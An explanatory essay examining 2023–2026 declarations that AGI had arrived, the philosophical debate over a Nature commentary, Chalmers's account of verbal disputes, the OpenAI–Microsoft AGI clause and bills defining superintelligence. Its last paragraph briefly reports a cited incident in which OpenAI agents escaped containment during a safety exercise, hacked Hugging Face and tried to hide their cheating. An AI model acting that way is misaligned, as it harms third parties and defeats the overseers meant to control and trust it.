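People had announced AGI, or something close to it, well before the *Nature* commentary. In March 2023, a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on OpenAI's GPT-4. The team tried the model on tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it was an early and still incomplete version of AGI, which they defined as a system with broad intellectual abilities at or above the human level. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that many critics accused the team of exaggerating for commercial reasons, since Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "still flawed, still limited".

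Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, predicting that people decades from now would recognise the leading models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI, whatever their flaws. Their evidence was that LLMs could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but he thinks LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

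Agüera y Arcas also treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he counts the first LLMs as general even though they were barely articulate. His bar is lower than the commentary's, because the four authors require depth as well as breadth, and a barely articulate model could have breadth but not depth.

### Sequoia and "the ability to figure things out"

In January 2026, a few weeks before the commentary appeared, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published Sequoia's *2026: This is AGI*, an essay addressed to people who start companies. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out." Sequoia admits that it has no authority to propose a technical definition ("We are investors") and that such a loose one won't settle any philosophical debates. What matters to someone with work to do, on this view, is that the AI gets it done. Sequoia thinks this takes three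 ingredients:

1. **Knowledge**, which a model gets from the first stage of its training. This was behind the success of ChatGPT in 2022.
2. **Reasoning**, which takes extra computing while the model works on an answer. OpenAI's o1 introduced it in late 2024.
3. **Iteration**, which means working towards an answer over many steps, fixing mistakes and deciding what to do next. Sequoia credits this to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which it thought had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks.

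Sequoia therefore calls agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI". In its example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The person has to impress senior engineers and enjoy posting on Twitter.

The agent starts by searching LinkedIn for job titles and finds hundreds of profiles, but titles don't show who is good at the job. So it searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers, and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. It then checks their Twitter accounts. About half are inactive or only repeat an employer's posts, but a dozen have a real following. Three of those have been posting less, which may mean they are losing interest in their current job. One has just started a new job and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works for a company that recently laid off marketing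 staff, and the agent drafts her a friendly email 31 minutes after starting the search.

The example illustrates what Sequoia means well, because the agent changes its method when the obvious one fails. It's weaker as evidence, because Sequoia doesn't identify the founder or the agent, and the story ends before anyone learns whether the woman wanted the job or would have been good at it. She might have been posting less because she was busy. The agent may also have discarded better candidates, which a founder with a shortlist of one can't easily check.

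Sequoia concedes that "agents still fail". They invent facts, lose track of what they are doing, and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. It expects developers to fix these faults, and bases its optimism on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Sequoia put the length that agents could handle reliably at the time at about 30 minutes. Its forecast amounts to

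$$h(m) = 30 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{m/7},$$

where $h$ is the length of task and $m$ is the number of months since January 2026. An eight-hour working day is 16 times as long as 30 minutes, which takes four doublings, or 28 months. That gives the spring of 2028, and Sequoia's date for a full day's work is 2028. A working year of 250 days takes about eight more doublings and a century nearly seven more after that. Sequoia expected agents to reach these lengths in 2034 and 2037, both within about a year of what the formula gives.

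### What became of the forecast

On well-specified software tasks, progress was much faster than Sequoia expected. Sequoia's formula gives a task length of 66 minutes for 1 September 2026. Naam's rough estimate for the leading models on that date, at an 80 percent success rate, was 26.7 hours, about 24 times as long. Task length would have had to double every six weeks to grow from 30 minutes to that level in eight months. If 80 percent counts as reliable, agents passed the length of a full working day well over a year before Sequoia predicted.

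Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, however, are about 12 and 9 minutes, both below the 30 minutes that Sequoia took as its starting point. So Sequoia was far too cautious about the kind of task METR measures, but probably too generous about the work that businesses pay for, which was what it cared about.

Sequoia also proposed hiring as a test of AGI, and listed products that it said already functioned as workers, including a lawyer, a recruiter and a mathematician. Its claim about the mathematician has held up best, although the famous proofs of 2026 came from models other than the product Sequoia named. In most of the other roles, the office tests from late in the year suggest that AI works as an assistant whose work someone has to check.

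By April, Sequoia was describing the ingredients differently. Its *AI Ascent 2026* reports that Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents at the firm's annual conference and listed models, tools and harnesses. Tools and harnesses lie outside the model, but an investor has no reason to object to that.

### One system, two verdicts

Sequoia's claim that AGI has arrived differs from the commentary's. The commentary doesn't require autonomy, while Sequoia's third ingredient requires a system to keep working and correcting itself without instructions for each step.

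Suppose the founder gives the recruiting request to a model in an ordinary chat window without internet access. The model explains how to search for speakers, compare their followings and spot someone who might be ready to move, and it writes an excellent email. It can also discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish poetry like a specialist. But the founder has to run every search and report the results. This model has general intelligence by the commentary's standard, because it has breadth and depth, but not by Sequoia's, because it can't find a candidate on its own.

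Suppose the founder now installs software that lets the same model search the web and act on what it finds. The system would then count as AGI by Sequoia's standard, which it did not before, even though the neural network is unchanged. Its status under the commentary's standard would stay the same.

Conversely, an agent might recruit for hours and recover from every dead end, but be unable to explain a poem or solve a school physics problem. The commentary would exclude it for lack of breadth. Sequoia might well accept it, since "figure things out" doesn't specify how many kinds of things, and Sequoia's first examples of AGI are coding agents.

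### How people received the commentary

Philosophers responded within hours, mostly on two blogs. At Leiter Reports, which drew 51 responses, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the commentary's conclusion had been true for more than two years. Another supporter, who had got an elegant answer from ChatGPT to a physics problem that only a handful of pupils at school could solve, wondered why most people so badly wanted the commentary to be wrong. At Daily Nous, Martin Peterson found the article "pretty good and convincing" and reminded critics that it was a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper.

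Most of the detailed responses were hostile. Tim Maudlin rejected inferring intelligence from behaviour, and Brian Leiter agreed with him, calling LLMs "very good mimics of thinking". Patrick Lin thought the case seemed to depend on behaviourism and the Turing test, which would be "a huge liability". Will Conner was shocked by the poor quality of its replies to objections. Elisa Freschi called the article self-aggrandising and surprisingly undeveloped for a piece with two philosophers among its authors. One reader with a doctorate in AI and 35 years of related work mocked the four authors.

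These threads are a poor sample of professional opinion. People annoyed by an article are more likely to comment on it, Lin had taken only a quick look, and at least one other commenter had no access to the text. Some of the more knowledgeable commenters also took neither side. One called LLMs "uncanny partial agents" that had mastered some real parts of human intelligence and barely started on others.

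Coverage elsewhere was friendlier, including a sympathetic account in Mindplex on 5 February. In a blog post from the same month, Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, called the commentary "rather excellent" but announced only the arrival of "AjoGI". Duraisamy defines this as expert-level competence at many cognitive tasks, with gaps, judged by what a system does rather than what it "is", and thinks full AGI is still to come, though not far away.

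*Nature* later printed critical letters from Vannacci and from Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Vannacci's objection about mechanism belongs with the question "Can intelligence be inferred from behaviour alone?", and the complaint that models lack flexibility and reliability belongs with "Do the models cope with unfamiliar and long tasks as people do?" The four authors seem not to have answered either letter in print. Chen sent Leiter a link to the article for readers to use, but none of the four signed a response there.

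### More declarations in spring and summer

Later in February, a writer on an online forum announced in *AGI is Here* that AGI had arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, after using them for a little over two weeks. The writer tried to recall what AGI would have meant in 2018, before GPT-2, and came up with abilities such as novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. Using an old standard is a sensible precaution against making the standard harder or easier to meet as models improve, but the writer reconstructed this one from memory eight years later, after already using the new models.

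Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made his claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. He was thinking of OpenClaw, a popular kind of AI agent, but he later put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

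Building a company worth $1 billion is both too hard and too narrow a test of general intelligence. Almost every human would fail it, while a system could pass through one lucky product and be hopeless at most other things. In August, Huang told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Because the second claim covers only certain tasks, it is not a claim of general intelligence.

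### September 2026: the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The evidence included demonstrations of Astra formatting a contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court. OpenAI also reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and that it had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

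Brockman didn't settle on a definition. At the briefing he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was a little more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said a system has to be able to learn from you and adapt to your needs, but it doesn't matter much whether it does so by changing its network or by writing notes to itself. He also predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a forecast about what people will call AGI, and it could come true even if they don't agree on what the word means.

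On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term or qualifying the claim. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra, noted that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and added that 400,000 more were on the way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its Texas site the birthplace of AGI. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI's official launch posts listed test results and didn't use the term AGI.

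| Who and when | What AGI meant | Evidence | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft team, March 2023 | Broad abilities at or above human level | GPT-4's work in several fields | Investment in OpenAI |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Generality, even at a modest level | LLMs doing untrained tasks | Google builds LLMs |
| Sequoia, January 2026 | Ability to figure things out | Coding agents, METR's trend | Investments in start-ups |
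| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Breadth and depth of an individual person | Conversation, expert tests | Academic reputation |
| Huang, March 2026 | Building a $1 billion company | Popularity of OpenClaw | Chip sales |
| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | Left vague | Astra's abilities | Launch of Astra |
| Huang, 6 September 2026 | Not stated | Astra | Chip sales, stake in OpenAI |

A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it matters most when a speaker offers neither a definition nor an argument, because the listener then has to rely on the speaker's word. The commentary compares well with the other announcements. Its authors may enjoy the attention, but they stated a definition and answered objections, so readers can identify where they disagree. Readers can't do that with Huang's post. Sequoia's definition is very loose, but later measurements could test its forecast.

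The dates also conflict. If the commentary is right, general intelligence had arrived by February, at least seven months before Brockman and Huang's September announcements. Anyone who thinks Astra was the first AGI has to use a stricter standard than the commentary's and reject its conclusion about the earlier models. The announcements therefore can't simply be counted as further support for the commentary.

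### Who refused to call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim that it was AGI. This refusal carries the most weight because ARC Prize's games supplied the most striking evidence that Astra could adapt to something new. ARC Prize had already warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard in response to Astra's results. It has an interest too, since it designs benchmarks and is already planning the next one.

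Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the games measure one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He added that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general". The commentary is consistent with that view, but it argues that enough different evidence can still support a verdict.

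Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. It includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. That objection is fair at least for the screenplay, which very few educated adults could write. Forrester, which sells research to businesses, itself declares in that title that AGI has arrived, and thinks independent critics keep raising the standard for it.

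*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the first day of trading after Huang's post. Share prices reflect too many things to be a good test of investors' expectations, and the economist Basil Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) instead. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real rates by about a point. They had risen by three to four points since 2021, but Astra hardly moved them. This suggests that investors didn't expect Astra to transform the economy. It doesn't show that they thought Astra unintelligent, and the commentary's definition of general intelligence doesn't involve economic growth.

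Halperin also tried a smaller test, asking GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. The need for supervision counts against Sequoia's kind of AGI much more than the commentary's.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed. The society began by noting that no test is generally accepted and that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. Among the older proposals, the coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, the robot student test requires it to earn a university degree, and the employment test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The commentary would exclude the coffee test, at least in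 part, because it requires a body.

The society had no results from Astra for some tests. Its evidence on the Turing and Lovelace tests came from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. On newer benchmarks, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Astra also scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

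A score of 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam is a very strong result by the commentary's human standard, because the exam has expert questions in dozens of subjects and no individual would come close to that score. The same score would be a serious failure on a test that ordinary people find easy. The society's figures therefore each need a human comparison before they can be used to judge whether Astra has human-level general intelligence.

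Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The society's comparison includes their list, but the society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. The comparison neither supports Huang's unqualified statement nor shows it to be false.

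## Does it matter whether these systems are called AGI?

Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize did not, although neither questioned the model's test scores. People who agree about what a model can do may be disagreeing only about a word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* explains this kind of disagreement with an example from William James. A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, which always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute.

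Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some expression. It is *merely* verbal if nothing important depends on how they use the expression. The test that Chalmers proposes, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask the people involved to state some part of their disagreement without it.
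3. If they can, the dispute is at least partly about something else. If they can't, it was probably only verbal.

We can check whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without "planet", two people arguing about whether Pluto is one may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else, but lawyers at a trial who can't say "murderer" can still disagree about whether the defendant held the knife. The result depends on who is arguing as well as on the claim, so we have to test the commentary against each of its critics separately.

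### The commentary and three of its critics

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the commentary of changing the definition of AGI. Chalmers suggests settling disputes about definitions by replacing the contested word with two numbered ones. Here, AGI-1 could mean abilities as broad and deep as an individual person's, and AGI-2 could mean robust competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Both sides could then agree that the models of February 2026 had a good deal of AGI-1 but fell short of AGI-2. If they did, the argument over who changed the definition would be only about the word.

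But another disagreement would remain, about what we can conclude from a good test result. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1960s in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. They argue that this success doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning. We could investigate that without deciding whether the pigeons were intelligent, for instance by testing whether they also recognise a person in a line drawing.

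Eryk Salvaggio almost applies the test himself when he writes, in his essay for Tech Policy Press, that we can call a system AI, AGI or a word processor, but that a name is useful only if it helps us see the system clearly. His remaining disagreement with the commentary is about written language. The commentary calls language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality." Salvaggio thinks that text itself contains no knowledge, and that readers treat it as if it did. Part of this disagreement can be tested by checking whether models give people correct and useful information that was not in their questions.

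Edward Feser can also state his objection without the banned word "intelligence", since he denies that operations on symbols could ever amount to forming concepts. If we also ban "concept", "meaning" and "understanding", he may have no words left to state his view. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and warns that it doesn't show that a dispute is verbal. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would make moral disagreements impossible to state, but they would still be real.

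So the commentary's disputes with these critics are only partly verbal. These factual questions remain without the words "AGI" and "intelligence":

- How much worse does a model do when a familiar task changes slightly?
- Can it use what it learned in one field in another, without extra training?
- Does it become less confident when the evidence is poor?
- How much of its success depends on people who set the task and correct the work?
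- How much about the world can a system learn from text?

The answers can differ between models, and some changed a good deal during 2026, so a useful answer has to name a model. Announcements about "AI" in general often leave this out.

### Is the question itself the problem?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, who wrote *Turing cycles*, objects more to the commentary's question than to its argument. One reason is that the commentary shifts from discussing general intelligence to using the term "AGI". Magnus thinks people needed the new term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover every kind of machine learning, including neural networks, which hardly anyone called AI in the 1990s. "AGI" came to mean something beyond ordinary AI, and many people now use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". A reader who accepts a modest claim about general intelligence may therefore come away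 believing a much more dramatic one.

This history is incomplete, since Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, long before the current marketing of AI. But Magnus is right about how people now hear the term, and the commentary could have avoided some of the confusion by using only "general intelligence".

Magnus also objects to "general intelligence" itself, because the history of twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat a collection of related abilities as one thing. This objection is stronger for LLMs than for people. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, while LLMs' abilities are more uneven, so calling a model generally intelligent gives an employer less information than calling a person generally intelligent.

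### A contract that depended on the word

Some verbal disputes matter a great deal. Chalmers mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, had a similar problem over what counts as AGI, with much more money at stake.

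*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which Willison considers too vague for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

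Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. If a rival gave away an equally capable model, OpenAI's system might never be able to earn $100 billion, and would fail the test without being any less intelligent.

In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI (2025) listed the terms that depended on the outcome, and OpenAI (2026) announced their replacements the following April.

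| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's sharing of revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
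| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

The October terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The *Nature* commentary, by four professors, appeared while those terms were in force but couldn't trigger them. Later that month, the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged.

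The April agreement made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" in September, but by then using the term no longer affected how long OpenAI had to share its revenue. The companies had in effect used Chalmers's method by removing the disputed word and writing down the dates and limits they cared about.

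### Laws and bills

At least one American law uses the term. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, requires senior defence officials to plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. Congress thus treated AGI as a future technology less than two months before the commentary argued that it already existed.

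The act doesn't define AGI, but an earlier version did. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes that version's definition, AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", which is close to the commentary's starting definition. *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), an earlier bill for such a committee, included "Artificial General Intelligence" in the committee's name. The final law changed this to "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The definition has little effect on the committee's duties. Whether or not anyone has built AGI, the committee has to meet every three months and report by the end of January 2027.

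The wording of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar could have mattered much more. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released in early September 2026, proposed to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. It defined superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most writers would use "AGI", not "superintelligence", for a system that only matches people. If the commentary was right about February's models, and "human" meant an ordinary individual, this definition would have covered models that the public was already using.

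The definition was stricter when the two lawmakers unveiled the bill later that month. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), superintelligence now meant a system that *exceeds* human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that only equals a person would not meet the first part. It is less clear whether that part covers a system that exceeds people in mathematics but trails them in office work.

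The bill may ban current models whether or not they are AGI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, points out that it also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. In their press release, the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. On that description, the models would be illegal.

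Other lawmakers have relied less on the comparison with humans. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a British bill that would ban AI able to cause serious damage to national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. This definition might cover an AI that could only break into government computers and might exclude one that could teach every school subject. The bill is unlikely to pass, because Parliament rarely has time for bills that the government doesn't support.

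The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, would make developers of "advanced" AI systems take part in government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, but developers would have to take part whether or not their systems had reached the human level. Similarly, the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" among the terms to define. According to a handbook from Aspen Digital, even "AI" has no single correct legal definition, because each choice affects whom a law covers and how officials enforce it. A lawmaker who wants to prevent cyberattacks can write a rule about cyberattacks, so that courts don't have to decide what general intelligence is.

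### Trust and preparedness

A word can also matter because of its associations. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". Two people may agree on exactly what an interrogator did and disagree only about whether to call it torture, but the public's attitude to the act may depend on which of them it believes. Salvaggio, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, and the commentary all seem to treat "AGI" as having some of this power, though their concerns about its effects differ.

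We learn to trust other people by getting to know how they think, asking for their reasons and comparing their judgement with our own. Salvaggio believes the AGI label encourages people to trust a machine without doing this, assuming it has judgement because its writing sounds thoughtful. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a similar worry about institutions. They write that as scientists and officials come to rely on AI, overestimating it "risks misallocating trust, responsibility, and authority."

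Suppose a housing office uses a model to rank applicants. If the staff hear that it has general intelligence, they may assume it would notice a missing document, as a colleague would, and stop checking. If the model then wrongly rejects a family, the staff may blame it, and the family may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility for the decision.

Under English law, the office could still be liable. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a British legal taskforce found that employers could be liable for harm from their employees' use of AI, and professionals for failing to use reasonable skill and care. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at the firm, expects liability to stay with the people and organisations that design, deploy and use these systems. Calling the model AGI doesn't mean it can be sued. But a court case comes after the harm, and the family would have to know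 that a model was involved.

In Johnson's account, the commentary is more concerned that fear of social upheaval leads some people to refuse even to consider that machines have become intelligent. Leon Bergen adds that our poor understanding of these systems matters more as they become more capable. The commentary also says that growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. David Danks says that AI can now affect the world without a human in between, and that the better future people want from it "should have ethics and safety baked in."

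These warnings are compatible. The same person could trust a chatbot's medical advice too much and give too little thought to what thousands of agents might do to a computer network. People can also prepare for AGI without believing that it has arrived, as Congress showed by setting up the defence committee. The authors' worry is still partly justified there, because officials who think AGI is years away may feel no need to hurry.

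Nobody in this exchange provides evidence about the effect of the label itself. To measure it, researchers could give two groups the same answers from the same model, tell only one group that the model is AGI, and count how often each group checks the answers. If the label made no difference, Salvaggio's concern about trust would apply to fluent writing in general, not specifically to the word "AGI".

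### Consciousness, moral status and danger

Salvaggio says that the public often takes "AGI" to mean a machine that is aware of what it knows. The commentary's definition doesn't imply such awareness. Someone who accepts that LLMs have enough breadth and depth can consistently believe that LLMs experience nothing, or have no opinion. Inferring that LLMs are conscious from the label would require a further premise, such as that nothing can be intelligent without having experiences. But anyone who believes that should settle whether LLMs are conscious before accepting the label, and the commentary's evidence about their performance wouldn't be enough.

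Moral status is a separate question. A being has moral status if we ought to consider its interests for its own sake. Newborn babies and dogs can't do the cognitive tasks that adult humans can, but it is wrong to hurt them. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, a highly intelligent system that feels nothing has none. Some philosophers, following Kant, base moral status on the capacity to reason and choose one's own ends. General intelligence is more relevant on their view, but the commentary concedes that current LLMs don't form goals of their own. Accepting that a model is AGI may therefore be a reason to investigate whether it has interests, but it doesn't show that deleting the model would wrong it.

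The label is also a poor guide to danger. A program that only finds flaws in hospital software could do enormous harm, while a generally intelligent system that only answers gardening questions might do none. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The attack was just as serious whether or not the agents were AGI. But a generally intelligent system does have many abilities that it or someone else could misuse, so we learn little about the other dangers by testing it for one, such as hacking.
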